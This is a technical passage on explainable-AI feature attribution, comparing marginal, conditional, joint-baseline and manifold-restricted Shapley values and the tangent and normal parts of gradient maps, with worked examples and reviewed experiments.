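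A stronger argument of theirs is that methods that only switch features on and off cannot measure how the output changes in between. For $f(x) = \sin x$ at $x = \pi$, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or set to 0, so these methods give the feature a score of 0, although the slope there is −1. The reverse happens in saturation, where the slope is 0 but switching the feature off changes the output.

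The neighbourhood is a free choice, but restricting it to inputs that resemble the data does not by itself determine the scores. In the two-feature example, $x_1 + cx_2$ matches model B perfectly on the data for every value of $c$. A fit that prefers small coefficients would give $x_2$ a score of 0, while the gradient gives it 10. The score of $x_2$ must therefore come either from the model's behaviour away from the data or from a convention built into the method.

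## What goes wrong when features are removed and the input no longer resembles the data?

A network needs a value for every feature, so LIME and SHAP replace the features they remove, and the replacements may contradict the features that remain. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from US census records. If a method keeps the entry "never married" and takes the relationship column from someone else's record, it can produce a husband who has never married. The model still returns a score for this record, and the method uses that score in its explanation.

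Removing features often produces inputs that don't resemble the data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, altered real records the way LIME does, projected the originals and the altered copies onto two dimensions, and found that the two groups had clearly different distributions. The same problem occurs with images of digits, since an image that takes half its pixels from a six and half from a four is rarely a digit.

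### Marginal and conditional value functions

A Shapley value averages what a feature adds to $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The two main definitions of $v$ differ in how they fill in the unknown features, which we write as $\bar S$:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

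The marginal value function draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional value function averages only over cases that agree with $x$ on the known features, so if $x$ is known to have never married, the relationship entry can't be "husband". Many researchers call the marginal version off-manifold and the conditional version on-manifold. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

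For example, suppose the data have two binary features that are always equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring half the time. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, and we want to explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where we know that $x_2 = 1$. The marginal version still draws $x_1$ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it queries the model at (0, 1), which never occurs. The conditional version uses the fact that $x_1$ must also be 1. Under the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.25, 0.25).

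Now take the model $g(x) = x_2$. It agrees with $f$ on all the data, and its conditional scores are also (0.25, 0.25), but its marginal scores are (0, 0.5), the reverse of those for $f$. In general, if a model returns 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1), $a$ at (1, 0) and $b$ at (0, 1), its marginal scores at (1, 1) are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{4}.$$

The data fix the sum of the two scores at 0.5, and the two impossible inputs alone determine how that sum is divided between them. A model with $a = 5$ and $b = -5$ would make the same predictions as $f$ on every real case, but its scores would be 2.75 and −2.25.

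Papers disagree about which version is standard. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes marginal replacement as the standard implementation, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Both cite the paper that introduced SHAP. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) suggests how this could happen. It lists the SHAP paper among those that compute the conditional value function by making assumptions about the data, such as independence. When features are independent, the two versions are the same. Readers of a SHAP explanation should therefore check which version the software computed.

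### How impossible inputs distort the scores

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional explanations on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector that separated the two groups perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those first five features received the five largest scores. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and about two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations had a much lower error rate at every noise level.

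The marginal method went wrong because it created outliers of its own. When it combined features from a point with hidden value 0 and a point with hidden value 1, the result broke the same pattern that a real outlier breaks, and the detector flagged it. Arguably, the detector was right to flag these mixtures and the marginal scores describe its responses accurately, but they are a worse explanation of why a particular point is an outlier.

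Averages over many explanations can mislead too. In another invented example from Frye and colleagues, the features can represent disease severity and treatment intensity, and the label can represent death. Severe cases get more treatment, and treatment slightly lowers mortality at any given severity. Averaged over the data, the conditional scores are positive for both features, and each can be read as that feature's share of the model's accuracy. The marginal score for treatment is negative, which would suggest that the feature makes the model less accurate. The score is negative because the marginal version gives too much weight to combinations that are rare in the data, such as intensive treatment of a mild case. A network that predicted the age of abalone from eight closely related body measurements also had a large negative marginal score.

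Explanations that use impossible inputs can also hide how a model treats real people. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then a second network that they penalised for responding to changes in the sex column. The two gave the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. The second network's marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores. The example with $f$ and $g$ shows how this can happen. If $x_1$ were sex and $x_2$ a column that always matched it, $g$ would treat men and women exactly as $f$ does, but its marginal score for sex would be 0. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the bias.

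### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional value function is hard to compute because it averages over cases that match the input on every known feature. With 784 pixels or continuous measurements, there may be no other matching case. Frye and colleagues propose two solutions.

Frye and colleagues' first method learns to fill in the unknown features. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model in which an encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over short codes and a decoder turns codes back into inputs. They add a second encoder that takes only the known features as input, and train it to produce the same distribution over codes as the full encoder. To estimate $v(S)$, they draw codes from the second encoder, decode them into complete inputs, and average the outputs of the model being explained.

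The second method skips the generation of inputs. It trains a surrogate network $g(x_S)$, which sees only the known features, to predict the original model's output on the full input. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,S}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\big],$$

where $x$ comes from the data and $S$ from the distribution that the Shapley formula uses. The best possible prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, which is exactly $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The surrogate has to be trained again for each new model, whereas the generative method can serve many models of the same data. In return, the surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision.

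The same loss, measured on held-out data, shows how good each estimate is. The loss cannot reach zero, because partial information does not fully determine the model's output.

| Data | Marginal replacement | Generative method | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

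The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional averages directly from matching cases. This gave an error of 0.0436, and the surrogate's error was close to that.

On the digits, the conditional maps were more concentrated and showed the pen strokes clearly, while the marginal maps were faint and diffuse. The conditional maps are therefore more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. The marginal scores came mainly from images that kept nearly all their original pixels. With fewer original pixels, the network could recognize little in the mixtures.

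Yeh and colleagues raise problems with both methods. The generative method does not guarantee that the completed input keeps the known features. When they trained it on small colour photographs, its samples changed pixels that should have stayed fixed, which altered the colour of a truck and of a bird.

Their objection to the surrogate is that the function that minimises its loss on a finite dataset averages $f$ over the training cases that match $x$ exactly on $S$. If every value in the data is unique, as is likely with continuous features, the only match is $x$ itself. Then $v(S) = f(x)$ whenever any feature is known, and every feature gets the same score whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues demonstrated this with the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and a third feature, $x_3$, that the model ignores. At an input with an unusually high $x_3$, a nearest-neighbour surrogate gave $x_3$ more credit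 than the other two features received on average, even with 100,000 data points.

This is a real danger, but it probably doesn't undermine Frye and colleagues' results. They chose their settings by the error on held-out data, where a surrogate that had merely memorised its training cases would do badly. Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation, which discourages memorising, may prevent the problem. A held-out error is therefore worth reporting with any conditional explanation.

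Researchers are still working on the estimation problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* replaces the purpose-built estimator with networks already trained to make predictions from tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features using copulas, which describe how variables depend on one another separately from how each is distributed.

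### Credit for features that the model ignores

The main objection to the conditional version is that it can credit features the model does not use, and better estimation would not change this. In the two-feature example, $f$ does not use $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) regard such scores as counterintuitive in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

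*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing and colleagues, 2019) gives a causal argument for the marginal version, summarised in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023). The argument distinguishes the features of the world from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Even if $x_1$ and $x_2$ always go together in the world, someone can set the model's second input to 1 without affecting the first. If an explanation is about the effect of setting inputs, then setting $x_2$ to 1 gives no information about $x_1$, and the right value is the marginal one, 0.5. The conditional value of 1 describes what we would learn by observing $x_2$.

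Frye and colleagues reply that the features a model uses are a poor guide to those it depends on, because any model can be rewritten in many ways that agree on all the data, as $f$ can be rewritten as $g$. The conditional version gives all of these the same explanation, which represents the information each feature carries about the output. To support this interpretation, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features in the drug data and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The resulting scores matched the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten. The scores from a common version of TreeSHAP were closer to the marginal ones, so exact Shapley values for a tree are not necessarily conditional.

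This reply works well when the features determine each other, since there is then nothing in the data to show whether the model uses $x_1$ or $x_2$. It is weaker when they are merely correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution, and have a correlation of 0.85. An input such as (0.5, 1) is then quite ordinary, and $f$ returns 0.5 there while $g$ returns 1, so the data do distinguish the two models. But knowing that $x_2 = 1$ leads us to expect $x_1$ to be 0.85, and the conditional scores for $f$ are

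$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.5 + (0.5 - 0.85)\big] = 0.075, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.85 + 0\big] = 0.425.$$

The feature that the model ignores gets 85% of the credit. Taufiq and colleagues drew 500 points from this distribution, and for more than 30% of them, the conditional version gave the ignored feature the larger score.

The two-feature example shows that no method can stay on the data, treat features alike, and still give ignored features no credit. Since $f$ and $g$ agree on the data, a method that stays on the data must give them the same scores. $g$ is also $f$ with the features exchanged, so if the method treats features alike, it must score both features equally. A method can therefore avoid crediting $x_2$ only by querying the model at impossible inputs or by favouring one feature in advance.

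Frye, Rowat and Feige take the second approach. Their asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional version but allow only some orders in which features become known, for instance causes before effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the scores in the example become (0.5, 0), and they are the same for $g$. The method therefore shows where the information comes from in the world, which may differ from the features the model uses. In the census data, sex had a fairly small conditional score. When the researchers put age, sex, native country and race before all other features, sex got the largest score, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours.

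The best choice of value function seems to depend on the question. An auditor who suspects that a lender discriminates by sex through other columns needs to know what information about sex reaches the decision, which suits the conditional version. The loan applicant who wonders whether declaring two more pets would change her score is asking about changing one input while the rest stay fixed. Her combination of answers may be rare in the data, but she can submit it, so the model's response to it matters. According to Yeh and colleagues, Chen and others also recommend choosing by use case.

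Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many versions of Shapley values give such different results that Shapley's uniqueness theorem no longer works as a justification. They propose Baseline Shapley, which takes unknown features from one fixed baseline and has its own uniqueness result. With the baseline (0, 0), it gives (1, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1) for $g$. The fixed baseline makes the comparison explicit, but the method still relies on the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, think that the game-theoretic formulation does not match the purposes people propose for it. They advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

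### Weighting the model by the density of the data

Yeh and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by designing a value function that respects both the model and the data. They start from a definition of robustness. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the data at $x$, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two models that satisfy

$$\max_x\, |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon.$$

The models can then differ a lot only where data are rare. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, they can differ by up to 1 at a point with density 0.01 and by up to 100 at a point with density 0.0001. A value function is strongly $T$-robust if, for any two such models, $v(S)$ differs by at most $T\epsilon$ for every $S$.

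Yeh and colleagues prove that neither Baseline Shapley nor the conditional version is strongly $T$-robust for any finite $T$. Their proof uses two independent, normally distributed features, the model $f(x) = x_1$, and the input $(0, t)$ with a very large $t$. They then change the model by adding a constant $C$ wherever $x_2$ is exactly $t$. This raises $v(\{x_2\})$ from 0 to $C$ under both value functions. Under the definition of robustness, the change to the model is still small because the data density at $x_2 = t$ is so low.

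The result is correct, but it is a weaker objection to the conditional version than it may appear. The proof uses an extremely rare input and changes the model's output at that input. Any value function that returns $f(x)$ when all features are known must fail this test, because the definition lets $f(x)$ change without limit as $x$ becomes rarer. In the two-feature example, no change at (1, 0) or (0, 1) can affect the conditional scores. The conditional version is sensitive to inputs that are rare but possible, because it divides by the density of the known features, which can be very small.

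To find a value function that passes, Yeh and colleagues require seven properties:

- Linearity: $v$ is linear in the model and also in the density.
- Symmetry: if two features play the same role in the model, the density, the input and the baseline $x'$, adding either one to $S$ has the same effect.
- Dummy: a feature that affects neither the model nor the density adds nothing.
- Null: with no features known, $v$ depends only on the model's output and the density at the baseline.
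- Efficiency: the difference between knowing all features and knowing none is $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.
- Set relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on inputs that share $x$'s values for the features in $S$.
- Robustness: $v$ is strongly $T$-robust for some constant $T$.

They prove that only one value function has all seven, which they call the joint baseline:

$$v_{\text{joint}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

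The proof first uses set relevance to fix the features in $S$ at their values in $x$, so that neither the model nor the density varies with them. By the dummy property, knowing these features is then the same as knowing none, and by the null property, $v$ can depend only on the output and density at the single point $(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Since $v$ is linear in both quantities, it must be their product times a constant, and efficiency sets the constant to 1. Robustness follows with $T = 1$ because the definition bounds this product.

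The formula follows mainly from the requirement of linearity in the density, while robustness and symmetry play no part in singling it out. Linearity in the density and efficiency, which explicitly makes $f$ times $p$ the quantity to be divided among the features, are both requirements that someone who wants to explain $f(x)$ has little reason to accept. The dummy property is also weaker than usual, since it guarantees a feature no credit only if both the model and the density ignore it.

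### What a joint baseline score measures

In the worked example with baseline (0, 0), the joint baseline method gives $v = 0$ for no features. It also gives 0 for either feature alone, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probability 0. With both features, it gives $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Each feature therefore scores 0.25, the same as its conditional score.

The scores agree only because the data is split 50–50. If (1, 1) makes up only 10% of the data, the conditional scores rise to 0.45 each, because the output of 1 is far above the average of 0.1. The joint baseline scores fall to 0.05 each, because the input is rare. If (1, 1) makes up 90% of the data, the conditional scores are 0.05 each and the joint baseline scores are 0.45 each. The conditional scores measure how far the output is from the average. The joint baseline scores have units of output times density, so they shrink for unusual cases,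 which may be the ones people most want explained.

Joint baseline scores also change when a constant is added to the model's output. Adding 10 everywhere leaves the differences between outputs unchanged, along with the marginal and conditional scores, but in the case where (1, 1) makes up 10% of the data, it moves each joint baseline score from 0.05 to −3.95. This ambiguity does not arise when the output is a probability. Yeh and colleagues point out that if the output is the true probability of a class, multiplying it by the density of the input gives the joint density of the class and the input. The score is then about how common such labelled cases are, which is meaningful but is not what the model computed.

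Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme example for a version that averages over many baselines. The features are two independent standard normal variables, and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density $p(x)$ contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model, so $f(x)p(x)$ depends only on $x_2$. As a result, $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, gets a score of 0 at every input.

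The joint baseline also needs an estimate of the density. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real inputs from masked ones. If it assigns an input probability $r$ of being real, the density is proportional to $r/(1-r)$. This takes much less computation than estimating conditional averages. In the census experiment, they kept $r$ between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so the highest density they could assign was about 9,800 times the lowest. The method multiplies by the estimated density, so errors in the estimate directly affect the scores.

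### The census and ImageNet experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on the same kind of census data. They trained a network to depend on sex, then altered it so that sex had the opposite effect in low-density regions. The two networks agreed on over 98% of the data. The score for sex became negative under Baseline Shapley and its randomised version (the marginal score). Two estimates of the conditional score fell by more than half, while the joint baseline score fell only slightly.

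This confirms that the marginal version is fragile, but the comparison with the conditional version is less convincing. One of the two conditional estimates came from a surrogate trained on the original model's outputs only at real data points, so changes to the model elsewhere cannot affect it. Yeh and colleagues therefore altered the surrogate itself, which is a reasonable warning about trusting someone else's surrogate but tampers with the explanation method rather than the model. The other estimate relied on the approximate density, whose lower limit gives impossible inputs some weight, and this may account for part of the drop. The researchers also used the estimated density to choose where to alter the network, which favours a method that multiplies by the same estimate.

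For images, they used 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a network with 80% accuracy. All the methods highlighted the object, but the joint baseline map covered less of it. For example, it marked an alligator's head where the others marked the whole animal. They then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly two quantities fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall.

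| Method | Output times density | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline did best on output times density, the quantity it explains. Plain Baseline Shapley did better than the joint baseline on the output alone, so the joint baseline gained robustness but described the model somewhat less well. The conditional surrogate did worst on both measures. Yeh and colleagues also removed random sets of pixels and compared the resulting fall with the pixels' total score. The rank correlations were all weak, at 0.182 for the joint baseline, 0.132 for Baseline Shapley and 0.119 for the surrogate.

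The joint baseline was faster to train, with 74 seconds for the density classifier against 2,976 for the surrogate. A single map still took about 30 minutes with any of the methods. To make the sampling work, the researchers set the joint baseline value to 0 whenever less than 80% of the image remained, so their maps depend entirely on mostly intact images.

### Keeping marginal replacement within the data

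Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, ManifoldShap, which leaves the model's output unweighted. One chooses a region $Z$ that contains the input and most of the data, and defines

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big].$$

The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that we set the known features instead of observing them. In the simplest case, we draw the unknown features as in the marginal version and discard any result outside $Z$. We use the density only to decide which inputs belong to $Z$, so moderate errors in estimating it do less harm than in the joint baseline.

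If $Z$ contains the points with density above a threshold $\tau$, ManifoldShap is strongly $T$-robust with $T = 1/\tau$. A threshold of 0.01 gives $T = 100$, which is a weak guarantee. Taufiq and colleagues therefore add a second definition of robustness, for two models that are close everywhere in $Z$ but differ arbitrarily outside it. ManifoldShap satisfies this definition with $T = 1$. The marginal, conditional and joint baseline versions fail to satisfy it whenever some of the data lie outside $Z$.

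The earlier argument about features that always vary together also applies to ManifoldShap. If $Z$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), ManifoldShap gives (0.25, 0.25) for both $f$ and $g$. With a larger $Z$, its scores move towards the marginal scores and become less robust, a trade-off that Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge.

They measured it with the correlated features described above. The true model used only $x_1$, and a second model differed from it only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often each method gave $x_2$ the larger score.

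| Method | True model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Joint baseline, averaged over baselines | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |

ManifoldShap was nearly as accurate as the marginal version on the true model and much more stable when the model changed. On two crime datasets, using models built to hide a dependence on race, it ranked race first in most cases, whereas each of the other methods more often ranked an unrelated feature first. Accuracy in these experiments means closeness to the marginal scores of the unaltered model. The results therefore support ManifoldShap for measuring the effect of setting an input, but they cannot show that conditional scores are wrong for measuring what information a feature carries.

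## How much of a gradient describes the model's behaviour on the data?

Gradient maps don't need replacement values for removed features, because they evaluate the model only at the input being explained. But their scores can still depend on how the model behaves away from the data, as with model B in the first section.

At a point $x$ on the manifold, we can split the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla f(x) = P\,\nabla f(x) + (I-P)\,\nabla f(x).$$

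The matrix $P$ projects onto the tangent directions at $x$, so the first part lies along the manifold and the second is at right angles to it. Model B's gradient, (1, 10), splits into the tangent part (1, 0) and the normal part (0, 10).

The model's values on the manifold determine the tangent part completely. Take a smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ that stays on the manifold and passes through $x$ at $t = 0$. By the chain rule,

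$$\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t))\Big|_{t=0} = \nabla f(x)\cdot\gamma'(0).$$

The left side depends only on the values of $f$ on the manifold, and the curves through $x$ cover every tangent direction, so if two models agree on the manifold, their gradients at $x$ have the same tangent part. Their normal parts can differ by any amount, because no curve on the manifold passes through $x$ in a normal direction. In practice, training determines even the tangent part only roughly, because the training set has labels only at separate points.

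### Two loan models with the same outputs

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a loan model that uses gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income and taxes paid. Everyone pays tax at 40%, so the third feature is always 0.4 times the second. The weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 4.1, −10) differ by 10 times the vector $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, which is at right angles to every possible applicant's feature vector. A man with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, in rescaled units, gets 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 from the first model and 0.9 + 2.05 − 2 = 0.95 from the second.

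The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so gender has the largest score in the first map and the smallest in the second. Both maps are correct derivatives, but someone who reads the second as a ranking of what drives decisions would conclude that gender hardly matters, although the two models disadvantage women equally.

This can happen unintentionally. When a linear model learns by gradient descent, every update to its weights is a weighted sum of training examples, all of which are at right angles to $n$. The weights' component along $n$ therefore keeps its random starting value, unless training also penalises large weights.

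Projecting onto the tangent plane removes this component. We subtract $\frac{w\cdot n}{\lVert n\rVert^2}\,n$ from the weights $w$, where the coefficient of $n$ is 0.04/1.16 for the first model and 11.64/1.16 for the second. The projected weights are approximately (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models. These weights still produce the same outputs on all the data, because 0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034 is about 0.1.

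The projected map reliably shows that income and taxes together have little effect, but how it divides that effect between them is a convention. It gives taxes some credit even though the first model does not use them, much as conditional Shapley values do. The division also depends on the units. If the bank recorded taxes in units a tenth of the size, the third feature would be 4 times the second and the projection would be about (0.9, 0.006, 0.024). Taxes would then account for 94% of the two features' joint contribution instead of 14%. This is less of a problem for images, where all pixels share one scale.

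### Any map, up to a small error

The main theorem of Anders and colleagues extends the example to curved manifolds and to any smooth model with bounded derivatives. Suppose that the data lie on a manifold of dimension $k$ in a $d$-dimensional input space, and let $h$ be any smooth rule that assigns a map to each input. Then some other model $\tilde f$ equals $f$ everywhere on the manifold, while its gradient satisfies

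$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}(x) - h_i(x)\right)^2 \le \frac{k}{d}$$

at every point $x$ of the manifold. Anders and colleagues write $d$ for the manifold's dimension and $D$ for the input's, so their bound is $d/D$.

The proof constructs the second model. Near any point of the manifold, one can choose coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_d$ in which the manifold is flat, so that it consists of the points where $z_{k+1}, \dots, z_d$ are all 0. In these coordinates, let

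$$F(z) = f(z_1,\dots,z_k) + \sum_{i>k} h_i(z_1,\dots,z_k)\,z_i.$$

On the manifold the sum is zero and $F$ equals $f$, but the derivative of $F$ in the $i$-th normal direction is $h_i$. These coordinates work only near one point, so the proof covers the manifold with overlapping patches and blends the local functions with smooth weights that add up to 1. All the local functions have the same value on the manifold, so the changing weights add nothing to the gradient there.

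The $d-k$ normal components match $h$ exactly, so only the $k$ tangent components, which are unchanged, can add error. Anders and colleagues rescale both maps so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which preserves the relative importance of the features. Each tangent component is then wrong by at most 1, so the mean squared error over all $d$ components is at most $k/d$.

The freedom in the normal directions is exact, but the bound of $k/d$ is weaker than it looks. For the generated digits, with $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}024$, it is about 0.01, and a blank map is closer than that to a target that gives 3% of the pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest 0. The limit of 0.5 also applies in the coordinates that follow the manifold, where a map whose pixel scores all lie within the limit can have a much larger component along a single tangent direction. The theorem also assumes that the data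 lie exactly on a smooth surface, and it doesn't establish whether a network of ordinary size can represent the second model.

Experiments from 2020 suggest that two networks can often give nearly the same outputs on the data but have very different explanation maps. Anders and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained the second network in each pair to reproduce the first network's outputs while producing maps that resembled an unrelated picture of the number 42. On test images, these maps reached a structural similarity of about 0.8 with that picture, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the greyscale datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR10. The paired networks therefore agreed closely, though not perfectly,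 on the data, but their maps would have seemed to show quite different reasons for their outputs.

This result concerns two models at the same input. A separate problem is that a small change to the input can also alter a single model's map. Anders and colleagues conclude that explanations should not be used as proof that a decision process is fair.

### What projection achieves and costs

Anders and colleagues propose reporting only the tangent part of the gradient. For the greyscale images, they found the tangent directions by fitting a 30-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours often show something quite different, so they trained an autoencoder for each class instead. They then used the directions in which the decoded image moves when the autoencoder's code changes slightly.

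The projected maps of the paired networks looked similar, which suggests that the original maps differed mostly in the normal directions. The projected maps were also less noisy. When the researchers trained networks to change the projected maps directly, the maps changed much less than the unprojected ones had. But the CIFAR10 computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors of the time, and the researchers expected larger images to be difficult.

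Pretrained generative models may have made this easier. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) estimates tangent directions with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adds a term to a classifier's training that aligns its gradients with them. It does this to study attacks that reconstruct private training images from a model. Models whose loss gradients aligned better with the tangent space were more vulnerable to these attacks, so alignment may reduce privacy.

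Projection discards the normal part of the gradient, however well we estimate the tangent space, so the explanation no longer shows the weakness that makes model B easy to fool. A projected score for pixel $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves along the part of that pixel's direction that stays on the manifold. It therefore describes only how the model distinguishes realistic cases.

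Most points on the path used by integrated gradients are off the manifold, so they have no tangent space to project onto. Anders and colleagues instead use the projection at the explained input for the whole path. They found that this gave more robust maps, but the argument that two models must have the same projected map no longer applies.

### How much of each map lies in the tangent space?

Bordt and colleagues measured the tangent share of ordinary maps. For a map $E$, they compute

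$$s = \frac{\lVert P E\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert},$$

which is 1 for a map entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it. A random map scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.1 for the generated digits.

On those digits, the average share was 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input. Because $s$ is a ratio of lengths, a share of 0.31 means that only about 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space. The other 90% lies in directions that the data leave undetermined, which dominate because there are 1,014 of them. The typical slope along a single tangent direction is still about three times the slope along a single normal one, so the network responds more to changes that occur in the data.

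For colour photographs, the gradient was closer to chance. The CIFAR10 gradient maps in the researchers' user study had an average share of 0.27, while a random map would have about 0.22, given the 144 dimensions they allowed for the manifold. Both figures depend on that choice, since a larger tangent space captures more of any map.

Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and images of the retina, the gradient had the lowest share overall. Gradient times input had the highest share on the small digits and on CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on handwritten letters and on the medical images. Enlarging the digit images to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation lowered the share for every method, although the shapes and the manifold's dimension stayed the same.

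On images of digits, gradient times input would probably align somewhat better with the data manifold than the gradient alone, whatever the network has learned. Multiplying by the input sets the score of every black pixel to 0, and the black corners of these images hardly vary along the manifold.

In the user study, participants compared pairs of maps without being told about explanations or manifolds. For the photographs they chose the map that better highlighted the object, and for the digits the one that looked more structured.

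| Comparison, with average tangent shares | Pairs shown | Chose smaller share | Chose larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: gradient (0.27) or gradient times input (0.43) | 300 | 36 | 217 |
| Digits: normal part (0) or tangent part (1) of a map | 600 | 0 | 580 |
| Digits: two random choices among the maps of one image (0.32 or 0.38) | 600 | 143 | 315 |

This is good evidence that people see more structure in maps that follow the data, though the preference was weaker when the shares were close. None of the questions tested whether a map was true to the network. In the 2022 version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues claimed that aligned maps are more "structured and explanatory". In the version published in 2023, they claimed only that these maps are more perceptually aligned, meaning that they show structure a person can interpret.

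A network can perform well without its gradients aligning with the data. Bordt and colleagues prove that, for suitable data, a two-layer network can classify every test case correctly while its gradient is entirely tangent for more than 49% of cases and entirely normal for more than 49%. This network has the largest possible margin between the classes, a solution that ordinary training tends towards under idealised conditions. On the digits, the tangent share began at chance, rose quickly in early training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. The early rise also occurred with random labels, so some of the alignment must come from the images alone.

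### Why robust models have recognisable gradients

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated throughout training, raised the average tangent share on the digits from 0.31 to 0.68. Researchers had noticed earlier that such networks have gradients that look meaningful to people, which they call perceptually aligned gradients. A robust classifier's gradient tends to trace the object, and following it repeatedly can turn noise into a rough picture of the chosen class, although no one trained the network to generate images.

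To explain this, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, define two ratios. Let $u$ be random Gaussian noise and $u_\perp = (I-P)u$ its normal part. Then

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_\perp)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\lVert (I-P)\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

A model is off-manifold robust if $\rho_1$ is small, meaning that noise normal to the manifold causes little of the model's total response to noise. Its gradient is aligned with the manifold if $\rho_2$ is small. Both ratios are 0 for model A and 100/101 for model B.

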